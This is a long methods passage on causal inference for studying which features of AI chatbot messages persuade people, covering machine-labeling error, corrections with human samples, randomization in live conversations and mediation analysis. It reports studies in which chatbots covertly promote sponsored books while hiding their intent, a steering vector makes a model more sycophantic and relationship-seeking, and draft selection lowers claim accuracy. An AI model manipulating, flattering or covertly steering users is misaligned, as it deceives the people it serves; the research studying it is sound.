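Other studies choose a feature in advance and only have to measure it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to change the political views of British adults. To study how the number of factual claims relates to persuasion, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. It read 668,823 messages one at a time and extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims, or about 0.7 per message.

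To check GPT-4o's counts, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages. The average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at $r = 0.87$, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is good evidence that GPT-4o and the fact-checkers were counting roughly the same thing, though it leaves several questions open.

All 198 messages in this check came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The experiments used many other models, including Llama models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, whose claims may be vaguer or harder to pick out of longer sentences. If GPT-4o overcounts claims in some models' messages and undercounts them in others', comparisons between those models will be biased, and this check couldn't have detected it.

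A correlation is also unaffected by scale. If GPT-4o had found exactly two claims for every one that the fact-checkers found, $r$ would be 1, but the estimated effect per claim would be half what it should be.

The researchers chose messages whose counts were spread evenly from 0 to 10, although most messages contain few claims. This spread raises the correlation because large differences are easier to rank. Here, a correlation of 0.87 implies a typical disagreement of about 1.8 claims. If disagreements were equally large in a collection where counts typically vary by only 1 claim, the correlation would be about 0.49. Disagreements are probably smaller in messages with few claims, so the true figure should be higher. Random miscounts matter less for the study's main comparison, which uses averages over many conversations with the same prompt, but a tendency to overcount under one prompt would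 not average out.

### What mislabeled texts do to an estimate

Suppose half of all answers are factual, and readers average 55 after factual answers and 50 after the others. The true difference is 5 pp. A labeler classifies 80% of each kind correctly, and its errors are unrelated to how readers respond. Of the answers labeled factual, 80% are factual, so their average is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54. The average for the rest is 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 50 = 51. The measured difference is therefore 3 pp.

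In general, the true difference shrinks by the factor

$p_1 + p_0 - 1$

where $p_1$ is the share of "factual" labels that are right and $p_0$ is the share of "not factual" labels that are right. Rare features suffer more. If only 10% of answers were factual, the same labeler would flag so many non-factual answers by mistake that $p_1$ would fall to 31%, and the 5 pp difference would appear as 1.4 pp.

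Labeling errors are sure to pull estimates too close to zero only when they are unrelated to the outcome, and often they are related. A labeler might mistake an authoritative tone for factual content, and readers may find that tone persuasive too. A labeler that counts numerals might flag answers full of dates that bore readers and miss strong facts stated in words. In the table below, the labeler is still right 80% of the time, but its errors are now related to persuasion. In one case, the answers it wrongly calls factual persuade 5 pp more than the average non-factual answer, and the factual answers it misses persuade 5 pp less than the average factual one. In the other case, both differences are reversed.

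| Labeling errors | Labeled factual | Labeled not factual | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the outcome | 54 | 51 | 3 pp |
| Labeler mistakes a persuasive tone for facts | 56 | 49 | 7 pp |
| Labeler mistakes boring numerals for facts | 52 | 53 | −1 pp |

Even a fairly accurate labeler can make a feature's effect look larger than it is or reverse its direction. The same errors can occur if the labeler reads the user's replies, because a reply like "good point, I hadn't thought of that" may make the previous answer look more factual.

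Errors in measuring a *confounding* feature cause a different bias. In the earlier example, facts added 2 pp, length added 3 pp, and 80% of factual answers were long, compared with 20% of the others. A computer can count words perfectly, but tone is harder to label. If the second feature were a sober tone instead of length, with the same numbers, the effect of facts would appear to be 3.8 pp without adjustment. Adjusting for perfect tone labels would give the correct 2 pp, but adjusting for labels that are right 80% of the time would give 3.3 pp, leaving most of the bias.

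### Correcting the labels with a random sample

Researchers can fix much of this if people label a randomly chosen subset of the texts by hand. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), another paper led by Egami, calls the approach design-based supervised learning. Let $\hat{A}_i$ be the machine's label for text $i$, $A_i$ the human label, $\pi$ the probability of choosing a text for hand-labeling, and $R_i$ a marker that is 1 for the chosen texts and 0 for the others. The corrected label is

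$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi}\left(A_i - \hat{A}_i\right)$

If a machine wrongly labels ten non-factual answers as factual and people check one in ten, the nine unchecked answers keep the value 1, and the checked one gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. The values add up to 0, the correct number of factual answers among the ten. No single corrected label makes sense by itself, but the totals are right on average, whatever kind of mistake the machine tends to make.

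The 2023 paper treats texts as outcomes. For a simple difference in average response between answers with and without a feature, the same method works with the corrected labels as weights. For example, the average response to factual answers is $\sum \tilde{A}_i Y_i / \sum \tilde{A}_i$. According to the lecture slides *LLMs for Social Science*, which cite a 2024 preprint by Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei, the approach extends to regressions with machine-made labels as predictors.

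The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that the researchers know each text's chance of selection, and that every kind of text has some chance of being selected. The 198 messages in the claim-counting study can't be used to correct the counts for Llama or Grok, because no message from those models could have been chosen. A random sample of the same size from all the conversations would have given at least a rough indication of the error in those counts.

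This step is needed even when the labels are highly accurate. According to *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, uncorrected labels can seriously bias an estimate and make its confidence intervals invalid even when 80% to 90% of the labels are right.

### Different labelers, different conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead to a different conclusion from human ones. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 language models do them with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of machine labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

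The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Random labels would have done so 53% of the time. For GPT-4o, 26% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels showed one in the model's labels, and 32% of the real differences disappeared. When GPT-4o found a real difference, the estimated size was off by 41% on average. Accuracy was an unreliable guide to whether the conclusions were right. On one task, a set of labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure but produced wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses.

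These rates probably overstate how often the labels would mislead a careful reader. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if it and the human result fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold, so a shift from $p = 0.04$ to $p = 0.06$ counts as an error, and mistakes were most common near that threshold. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and larger models did better within each family, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. But the researchers dropped texts on which human labelers disagreed, which made the tasks easier than real ones. The percentages may also be quite different when the labels mark the treatment, as in the parking example, rather than the outcome, as in these tests.

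The more worrying result is that the choice of model and prompt can change the conclusion. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the wrong direction. An evaluator who tries several labelers and keeps the one with the clearest result is therefore searching over codebooks again. The evaluator needs to choose the model and prompt before looking at readers' reactions, or report the results for every labeler tried.

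Using only 100 human labels and no machine labels brought the false positive rate down to about 10%, while mixing human and machine labels without a correction left it at 30% to 40%. Two corrections, design-based supervised learning and a related method, brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that a language model's output alone is not enough for valid estimates of this kind. Since many feature effects are only a few percentage points, an evaluator should plan for a hand-labeled sample large enough to detect them. This may mean well over 1,000 texts, because Baumann and colleagues still found wrong conclusions about 20% of the time even with that many human labels.

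## How can features be randomized in a live conversation?

In the experiments described so far, researchers prepared every text before anyone read it. But a chatbot writes its second answer only after the user has replied to the first, so researchers cannot prepare in advance two versions of a whole conversation that differ only in how many facts they contain.

A coin flip can still determine whether the first answer gives many facts or few. The two groups of users are alike up to that point, so a difference in their final agreement is an effect of the first answer. But this effect includes how the first answer changes what the user types next, how the model responds and when the user stops.

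Conversation length is therefore an outcome too. In the 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns, had to stop after ten, and averaged seven. (A turn is one message from the user and one from the model.) A feature that keeps people talking also exposes them to more claims. If researchers compared only conversations that reached five turns, they would drop different kinds of people from each group.

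Some people also leave before giving a final answer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. About 5.1% of the people assigned to a dialogue dropped out after it began, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message. The researchers checked that their results would hold even if everyone who left had kept their original belief.

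### The same reply from different people

Comparing only conversations in which users replied in the same way can mislead, even though it seems to start the second turn from the same place. Suppose 100 users get a first answer with few facts and 100 get one with many. Half of each group are sceptics, who would end at 40 on the agreement scale after few facts, and half are open-minded users, who would end at 70. Many facts add 2 pp for everyone.

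After few facts, all the sceptics and half of the open-minded users object. Many facts satisfy some of them, so only half of the sceptics object and none of the open-minded users do. Average final agreement is then:

| | Few facts | Many facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who object | 50 (50 sceptics, 25 open-minded) | 42 (25 sceptics) | −8 |
| Users who don't object | 70 (25 open-minded) | 62 (25 sceptics, 50 open-minded) | −8 |
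| Everyone | 55 | 57 | +2 |

When the analyst compares users who gave the same reply, facts seem to lower agreement by 8 pp, whichever reply the analyst picks, although they actually raise it by 2 pp. This happens because someone who still objects after many facts is a more determined sceptic than someone who objects after few, so users who gave the same reply differ in how sceptical they are. The analyst can adjust for views that users stated before the conversation without causing this problem, because the first answer can't have changed those views.

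### Randomizing the instructions

The easiest thing to randomize is the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Comparing two prompts identifies the effect of the instruction, including everything the model does differently because of it. A developer choosing between the two prompts needs to know this effect, but it is a poor substitute for the effect of a single feature, because an instruction rarely changes only one feature.

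Costello and colleagues measured what their prompts changed by having a language model rate the AI's first message in each conversation, before the participant had replied. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, it used less factual rebuttal (down 1.90 standard deviations, or SD), but more stories and analogies (up 1.83 SD) and more appeals to empathy and harm (up 0.58 SD). This prompt was much less effective at reducing belief. The missing facts are a likely reason, but the prompt also added stories and appeals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing facts. The researchers describe the prompt as removing a bundle of related features.

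Another prompt called for messages "as short as possible while still being persuasive". It cut the AI's words per conversation from 1,226 to 588 and its claims from 26.2 to 17.7. It also made the AI less warm, reducing rapport-building by 1.12 SD.

Models also don't always follow instructions. Suppose a model hedges in 70% of conversations when told to and in 20% otherwise, and the instruction lowers agreement by 1 percentage point. Dividing −1 point by the 50-point difference in hedging gives an estimated effect of hedging of −2 points, but this is valid only under the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the instruction affected users only by changing whether the model hedged. Dropping the conversations in which the model failed to hedge would be worse. The model may have stopped hedging because a sceptical user demanded a straight answer, so the remaining users would no longer be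 comparable with the other group.

### Choosing among drafts

An evaluator can instead have the model draft several replies and control which one the user sees. In a 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model trained to predict persuasion to pick the most promising of 12 or 20 drafts at every turn. With open models, this made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive, added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Because the selection rule favoured several features at once, the experiment identifies the effect of the rule, not of any single feature. The gain was smaller for models that AI companies had already trained extensively, possibly because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

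The same approach can target one feature. Suppose an evaluator generates 12 drafts of similar length, 4 of which hedge, and shows the user one at random. The probability of seeing a hedged draft is then one third, however sceptical the user is. This probability differs from turn to turn, so the evaluator has to save all the drafts to calculate it. The hedged drafts may also be vaguer or friendlier than the others, and the evaluator would have to adjust for that, as with any other collection of texts.

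### Limiting length, speed or time

Length seems easy to control, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that models followed a word limit only loosely. The researchers wanted AI messages to be as long and as slow as those of elite human debaters, who averaged roughly 50 words and a minute and a half per message. Unconstrained models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Delaying the messages was simple. To get the length right on average, the researchers gave the model a new target each day:

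$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$

Here $E$ is the debaters' average, $M_t$ is the model's average so far and $p_t$ is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. The model's final average was 55.

This limit made the AI about 4 percentage points less persuasive, but it also had many other effects. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. On 100-point scales, participants rated the AI's arguments 11.8 points weaker and enjoyed the conversation 6.4 points less, but found their partner 7.5 points more human-like. The number of turns barely changed (6.4 against 6.5). Because the experiment limited length and speed together, it can't separate their effects. Separating them would require two more groups, one with short, fast messages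 and one with long, slow ones.

Researchers can also limit how long each conversation lasts. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked to an ordinary or a more flattering chatbot for 2.5 to 4 minutes. The flattering chatbot therefore couldn't gain much influence by keeping people talking longer, though it could still write more in that time.

### A month with a steered chatbot

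*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used steering to study chatbots that behave like a friend. Its "relationship-seeking" feature covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user.

The researchers trained a steering vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. Adding the vector to the activations of Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets the dose, and the trial used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the unmodified model.

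In a calibration study, 297 people rated ready-made conversations and then held live ones. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose, with no significant linear loss of coherence. The researchers also simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its style midway, for example to talk like a close friend. On a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while strongly steered models ($\lambda$ of ±1.5) shifted by less than 0.25. Users are therefore much less able to undo the treatment when the model is strongly steered.

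The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their assigned chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people at each dose. The researchers separately randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started reached the final session.

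The main comparison is between the two positive doses and the two negative ones. The differences are in points on 100-point scales:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| User feels connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
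| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| AI seen as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 |

The relationship-seeking chatbots' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). Discussing emotional topics instead of policy left people with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD.

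Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. A trial that compared only the unmodified model with the strongest dose would not have shown this peak.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The average rate didn't differ significantly between positive and negative doses. Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder about parting from it. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so it counts tiny changes as well as large ones.

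The trial gives strong evidence about the effects of the assigned dose, but the table doesn't show what happens when a developer makes an ordinary chatbot friendlier. Half of each difference may come from the negative doses, which made the chatbot colder than the unmodified model. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already at a dose of 0.28. The vector also made the model more sycophantic (more likely to tell users what they want to hear), raising its score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to flattery, and testing a vector for sycophancy alone would help measure how much.

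A second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single session, found no effect of relationship-seeking on their wish for AI companionship a month later. This suggests that repetition matters, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

### A new coin flip at every turn

Holding the dose constant for a month can't show whether friendliness matters more in the first answer or the fifth. To find out, an evaluator can randomize the feature again before every answer. Let $F_t$ be the feature at turn $t$, $H_t$ everything that happened before that answer, and $Y(f_1, \dots, f_T)$ the user's final response to a given sequence of features. The assumption needed at each turn is

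$Y(f_1, \dots, f_T) \perp F_t \mid H_t$

Among users with the same history, those who get the feature at a given turn must not differ systematically from those who don't. Statisticians call this sequential ignorability. Assigning the feature at random guarantees it, as long as the probability of getting the feature depends only on the recorded history. Overlap must also hold at every turn, meaning that users with any given history have some chance of getting the feature and some chance of not getting it.

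If the evaluator flips a fair coin at each of two turns to decide whether to include a feature, the four possible sequences are equally likely, and the evaluator can compare their average outcomes. For hedging, $E[Y(1,0)] - E[Y(0,1)]$ is the effect of hedging only the first answer instead of only the second.

An evaluator may prefer more natural conversations, in which the chatbot is more likely to give extra figures to someone who objects. Of the 100 users in the earlier example who got few facts at first, the 75 who objected averaged 50 and the 25 who didn't averaged 70. If the chatbot gives extra figures to 80% of the objectors and 20% of the others, and the figures have no effect, users who get them will average 51.5 and users who don't will average 61.4, a misleading difference of −9.9 pp.

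Propensity-score weighting removes this bias. The 60 objectors who got figures count as 60/0.8 = 75 people, and the 5 others who got them count as 5/0.2 = 25. Both groups now average 55, so the difference is zero. For a whole sequence, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities from all the turns. This weighting accounts for what users said without comparing first answers among people who gave the same reply, the comparison that caused the bias in the table.

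Comparing every possible sequence requires many more users as conversations get longer. If a feature can be present or absent at each of seven turns, there are 128 sequences, and 2,000 users would provide only about 16 for each. A more practical approach is to estimate the feature's average effect at each turn, averaging over whether it was present at the other turns. At turn five, this estimate covers only people who are still talking, and they may be unusually patient or stubborn. Alternatively, the evaluator can draw each user's whole sequence in advance and compare all users by their planned sequences, including those who left early.

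Flipping a coin independently for each answer also produces chatbots that hedge in one answer and sound certain in the next. Users may react to the inconsistency, and a developer mostly wants to compare a chatbot that always hedges with one that never does. It therefore makes sense to assign conversations to "always hedge" or "never hedge" far more often than independent coin flips would.

### Where in a text a feature appears

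In *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) estimate effects of position within a fixed text. Their GPI method adjusts for a summary of a language model's internal state, and here they extend it from whole texts to sequences of segments such as sentences.

Some sequences of features hardly ever occur, so the method doesn't force a feature to be present or absent. It shifts the odds. If a segment has the feature with probability $p_s$, given which earlier segments had it, the new probability is

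$q_s = \frac{\delta_s p_s}{\delta_s p_s + 1 - p_s}$

With $p_s$ = 0.4 and $\delta_s$ = 2, the probability rises to 0.57. If a feature never occurs after a certain opening, its probability stays at zero, and the method needs no data on that case.

The main assumption is *sequential separability*, which requires separability within each segment but allows a change in one segment to alter later ones. An argument about a US law can satisfy this assumption, but the ideological slant of a passage can't, because changing the slant also changes the content and the framing. This method can be biased if either of its two main models is wrong, unlike the doubly robust methods for whole texts.

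Nakamura and Imai applied it to 2,085 responses from the Hong Kong experiment, using only texts with two arguments. Making the US commitment more likely to appear as the first argument clearly raised support for the protesters, while making it more likely to appear second had a much weaker effect. An average over both positions would not show this difference.

The method assumes that researchers randomly assigned the entire text before anyone read it. In a live conversation, the user writes part of the text, and a sceptical user's messages change the segments that follow. Researchers would therefore need to randomize again at each turn and include the user's messages in the history.

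### Reading someone else's conversation

In a yoked design, one person talks to the chatbot and another, chosen at random, reads the transcript. Both see the same facts in the same order, but the chatbot tailored its answers only to the first person.

The difference in their responses reflects both fit and the first person's participation in the conversation. A third group can help separate the two by reading transcripts from people who gave the same reasons for disagreeing as they did. Suppose live users shift by 10 pp, readers of a random transcript by 5 pp, and readers of a matched transcript by 8 pp. Better fit then accounts for 3 pp of the 5 pp difference between live users and readers of a random transcript. The other 2 pp come from taking part and from any fit that the matching missed.

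Two existing comparisons come close to this design, but both also change the amount of text, which yoked transcripts would hold fixed. Costello and colleagues replaced their dialogue with one message tailored to the participant's stated belief. The message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The gap may be larger in the second study because its message was less closely fitted to the reader, but the studies also differ in topic, models and length of message.

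Readers might also be swayed by seeing the original user give in. Researchers could test this by hiding the user's messages from a random half of the readers, though some answers would then make little sense. They should also sample from all the conversations, including those that users abandoned, because the completed ones may be unusually persuasive.

Yoking removes the link between a reader's scepticism and the number of facts in the transcript, but other features of the transcript remain confounders. If sceptics drew out the extra facts, the transcripts with more facts will also contain more objections, so the evaluator still has to edit the transcripts or adjust for the difference.

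## When can mediation analysis show why a model persuades?

Suppose researchers randomly assign users to a chatbot with one of two system prompts, and the prompt that asks for facts persuades more than the basic one. Because assignment was random, the researchers can attribute the difference to the prompt, but they cannot tell whether users responded to the extra claims, a more assertive tone or something else the prompt changed. They can use mediation analysis to try to find out. They measure a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that may change the outcome, and estimate how much of the effect passes through it. The mediator can be a feature of the text, such as the number of claims, or a state of the reader, such as trust in the chatbot.

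### Direct and indirect effects

Let $T$ be 1 for the facts prompt and 0 for the basic prompt. $M(t)$ is the number of claims a user would get under prompt $t$, and $Y(t, m)$ is the user's final agreement if prompt $t$ came with $m$ claims. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define the indirect effect as

$\delta(t) = Y(t, M(1)) - Y(t, M(0))$

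This keeps the prompt the same and changes the number of claims from what the basic prompt would have produced to what the facts prompt would have produced. The direct effect does the reverse:

$\zeta(t) = Y(1, M(t)) - Y(0, M(t))$

In an invented case, the facts prompt raises the number of claims from 5 to 20, and each claim is worth 0.1 pp. The prompt also makes the tone more assertive, which is worth 2 pp. Average agreement would be:

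| | 5 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 50 | 51.5 |
| Facts prompt | 52 | 53.5 |

The total effect is 3.5 percentage points, of which 1.5 are indirect (through the number of claims) and 2 are direct. Users never see the prompt, so the "direct" effect also reaches them through the text, via features other than the number of claims.

If claims persuaded more in an assertive tone, the last cell might be 54.5. The indirect effect would then be 2.5 pp under the facts prompt and 1.5 pp under the basic one, so there would be no single indirect effect. The total effect always equals the indirect effect under one prompt plus the direct effect under the other.

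The experiment measures only the 50 and the 53.5. No participant gets the facts prompt together with the number of claims the basic prompt would have given them. In an ordinary experiment, the outcome missing for one person is at least observed in others. Here, no one receives the missing combination, so mediation analysis has to fill in its outcomes by assumption.

### The usual method and its assumption

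The usual method, which Baron and Kenny popularized in 1986, fits two regressions:

$M = \alpha + aT + e_1$

$Y = \gamma + c'T + bM + e_2$

The first regression gives $a$, the number of claims the prompt adds. In the second, $b$ is the difference in agreement associated with one more claim among users with the same prompt. The product $ab$ is the estimated indirect effect, and $c'$ is the direct effect. With the correct values in the example, $ab$ is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 pp and $c'$ is 2 pp.

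Randomizing the prompt is enough to estimate $a$. To estimate $b$, researchers also need *sequential ignorability* of the mediator:

$Y(t', m) \perp M \mid T = t, X = x$

Among users with the same prompt and the same recorded background $X$, the number of claims must be as good as randomly assigned, and overlap must hold. The experiment guarantees neither condition because it randomized only the prompt, and the number of claims then depended on the user and the model.

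Suppose that, under either prompt, sceptics argue back and therefore receive 10 more claims than other users, but would shift by 3 pp less if the number of claims were equal. The extra claims increase their shift by 1 pp, so they end up shifting by 2 pp less than other users. In the regression, each claim then appears to *lower* agreement by 0.2 pp. The estimated indirect effect is 15 × −0.2 = −3 pp, and the estimated direct effect is 6.5 pp. The total effect is still correct, but the split between direct and indirect effects is badly wrong, and adding more users wouldn't improve it.

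The opposite error can occur when the same prompt also changes a second feature, such as tone. Suppose users are all alike, but the model follows the facts prompt more fully in some conversations than in others. Those conversations have 10 more claims, which shift users by 1 pp, and a more persuasive tone, which shifts them by another 1 pp. A regression that includes only claims credits them with the full 2 pp, so it estimates 0.2 pp per claim instead of 0.1 pp. If the basic prompt shows the same pattern, the estimated indirect effect is 3 pp, twice the true effect. According to a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, omitted mediators bias virtually every published mediation analysis in this way.

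Asking users about their views beforehand can help account for scepticism, but not for tone, because the prompt changes it. Imai and colleagues point out that the standard analysis can't handle a confounder that the prompt changes, even if researchers have measured it. Adding tone to the second regression works if the effects of claims and tone simply add up and nothing else interferes. If the effects interact, researchers would need to know what tone each user would have met under the other prompt.

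When the mediator and the outcome each have two values, such as many or few claims and agreeing or not, the experiment's results can't show whether the extra claims raised or lowered agreement without assuming sequential ignorability. Imai and colleagues calculated the full range of average indirect effects that fit the data without that assumption, and the range always includes zero, however large the experiment is.

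### Using the prompt as an instrument

An alternative is to ignore differences between users with the same prompt and compare only the prompts. This treats the prompt as an instrument, a randomized push that moves the variable of interest. Let $A$ be the number of claims that a prompt adds, $\beta$ the effect of one claim, and $D$ the combined effect of everything else the prompt changes. If these effects add up, the prompt's total effect is $\beta A + D$. Dividing by $A$ gives

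$\frac{\text{total effect}}{A} = \beta + \frac{D}{A}$

This equals $\beta$ only if $D$ is zero, which is the exclusion restriction. In the example, attributing the whole 3.5 pp to the 15 claims gives 0.23 pp per claim, more than twice the true 0.1 pp. The error of about 0.13 pp per claim is the tone's 2 pp effect divided by the 15 claims.

With several prompts, researchers can plot average agreement against the average number of claims and fit a line. Its slope is

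$\beta + \frac{\text{Cov}(A, D)}{\text{Var}(A)}$

where the covariance and variance are across prompts. The slope can therefore be right even if every prompt violates the exclusion restriction, provided that the prompts' other effects are uncorrelated with their effects on claims. The table shows two invented sets of four prompts. In both, a claim is worth 0.1 pp.

| Prompt | Claims | Effect of claims | Other effects, set 1 | Total, set 1 | Other effects, set 2 | Total, set 2 |
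|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Values | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 15 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts | 20 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 2 | 4.0 |

The slope is 0.24 pp per claim in set 1 and 0.1 pp, the correct value, in set 2. But the number of claims explains 96% of the variance between prompts in set 1 and only 24% in set 2, so a close fit doesn't mean that the slope is right. The fit is close in set 1 because the other effects rise with the number of claims.

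Variance explained is also different from the share of an effect that claims cause. In set 1, the facts prompt beats the stories prompt by 3.5 pp, and claims cause 1.5 pp of that gap, or 43%. In set 2, the gap is 1.5 pp, and claims cause all of it. Claims therefore cause a larger share of the gap in set 2, even though they explain less of the variance there.

The 2025 political persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues randomized prompts in this way and found that, across eight prompts, persuasion rose by 0.30 percentage points with each additional claim. Random assignment makes each prompt's average trustworthy, but the researchers chose the prompts, and asking for facts rather than stories probably changes more than the number of facts. With only eight prompts, a correlation of 0.4 between the number of claims and the prompts' other effects on persuasion could easily arise by chance,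 and recruiting more users would not reduce it.

Their estimate that claims explain 44% of the variability in persuasive effects needs the same care. They predicted the number of claims in each randomized condition, used those predictions to predict attitudes, and compared the gain in accuracy with the gain from predicting attitude change directly from the condition. The 44% is a share of the predictable differences among the conditions they tested. Adding a few prompts that altered only the tone would have lowered the percentage without changing the effect of each claim.

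### Averages and individuals

Averaging over a condition removes nearly all the differences between its users. In their 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.89 between claims and persuasion across 13 condition averages. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 pp for individual users' shifts and 3 pp for condition averages. Conditions would then account for 9/400, or about 2%, of the variance among users. A variable that predicted the averages almost perfectly would still be a poor predictor of which users change their minds.

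The relationship between the number of claims and persuasion can have opposite signs within and between prompts. In the example with sceptics, users who receive 10 more claims under the same prompt shift by 2 pp less, or −0.2 pp per claim. Comparing the two prompts gives +0.23 pp per claim. The true effect is +0.1 pp per claim. The within-prompt estimate is wrong because scepticism varies with the number of claims, and the between-prompt estimate is wrong because tone does.

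### How a chatbot sells books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. They randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books. Adding a visible "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the chatbot's share to 55.5%, a drop that chance could explain. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered the share to 40.7%.

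The mediation analysis tries to explain the 20.5 pp gap between open and hidden promotion. It covers the 1,207 people in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Language models coded every book description for eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that run it down. For each conversation $i$ and strategy $k$, Salvi and colleagues calculated a differential $\Delta_{k,i}$, which measures how much more the strategy favoured sponsored books than others. They then fitted

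$Y_i = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{11} \beta_k \Delta_{k,i} + \text{condition and model terms} + \varepsilon_i$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the person chose a sponsored book. The indirect effect of strategy $k$ is $a_k\beta_k$, with $a_k$ the difference in its differential between the two groups.

"Active hedging", which here means attaching caveats or warnings to a book, has the largest coefficient. A chatbot that hedged every non-sponsored book and no sponsored one would have a 20.9 pp higher rate of sponsored choices than one that treated all books alike. The next largest coefficients are for flat, perfunctory descriptions of the non-sponsored books (18.9 pp) and for linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes (11.8 pp).

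How much of the gap a strategy explains depends on both its coefficient and how much its use changed. When the chatbot hid its intent, its differential for active hedging fell from 55 to 38 points, which accounts for about 0.17 × 20.9 = 3.6 pp of the gap. The differential for flat descriptions fell from 42 to 8 points, which accounts for about 6.4 pp. Lavish praise had no significant coefficient, but its effect is hard to estimate because the openly persuasive chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, leaving almost no unpraised ones for comparison.

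Together, the eleven strategies account for 11.8 of the 20.5 percentage points, or 57%. Seven measures of style, such as word count, account for 74% when they replace the strategies in the analysis, and the two sets together account for over 90%.

The $a_k$ are causal because the instruction to hide its intent was randomized, and it did change what the chatbot wrote. The $\beta_k$ come from comparing conversations within a group, and Salvi and colleagues describe them as "partial associations rather than causal effects". They mention that something about a conversation may have both led the chatbot to use a strategy and made the person easier to persuade.

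One likely confounder is how well the sponsored book suited the reader. The chatbot's search tool returned five books at a time and marked one at random as sponsored, so some readers who wanted a thriller got a sponsored thriller and others got a sponsored memoir. A chatbot can more easily link the thriller to these readers' tastes and find fault with the alternatives, but they would also be more likely to choose the thriller without any persuasion. This would inflate the coefficients for personalization and active hedging.

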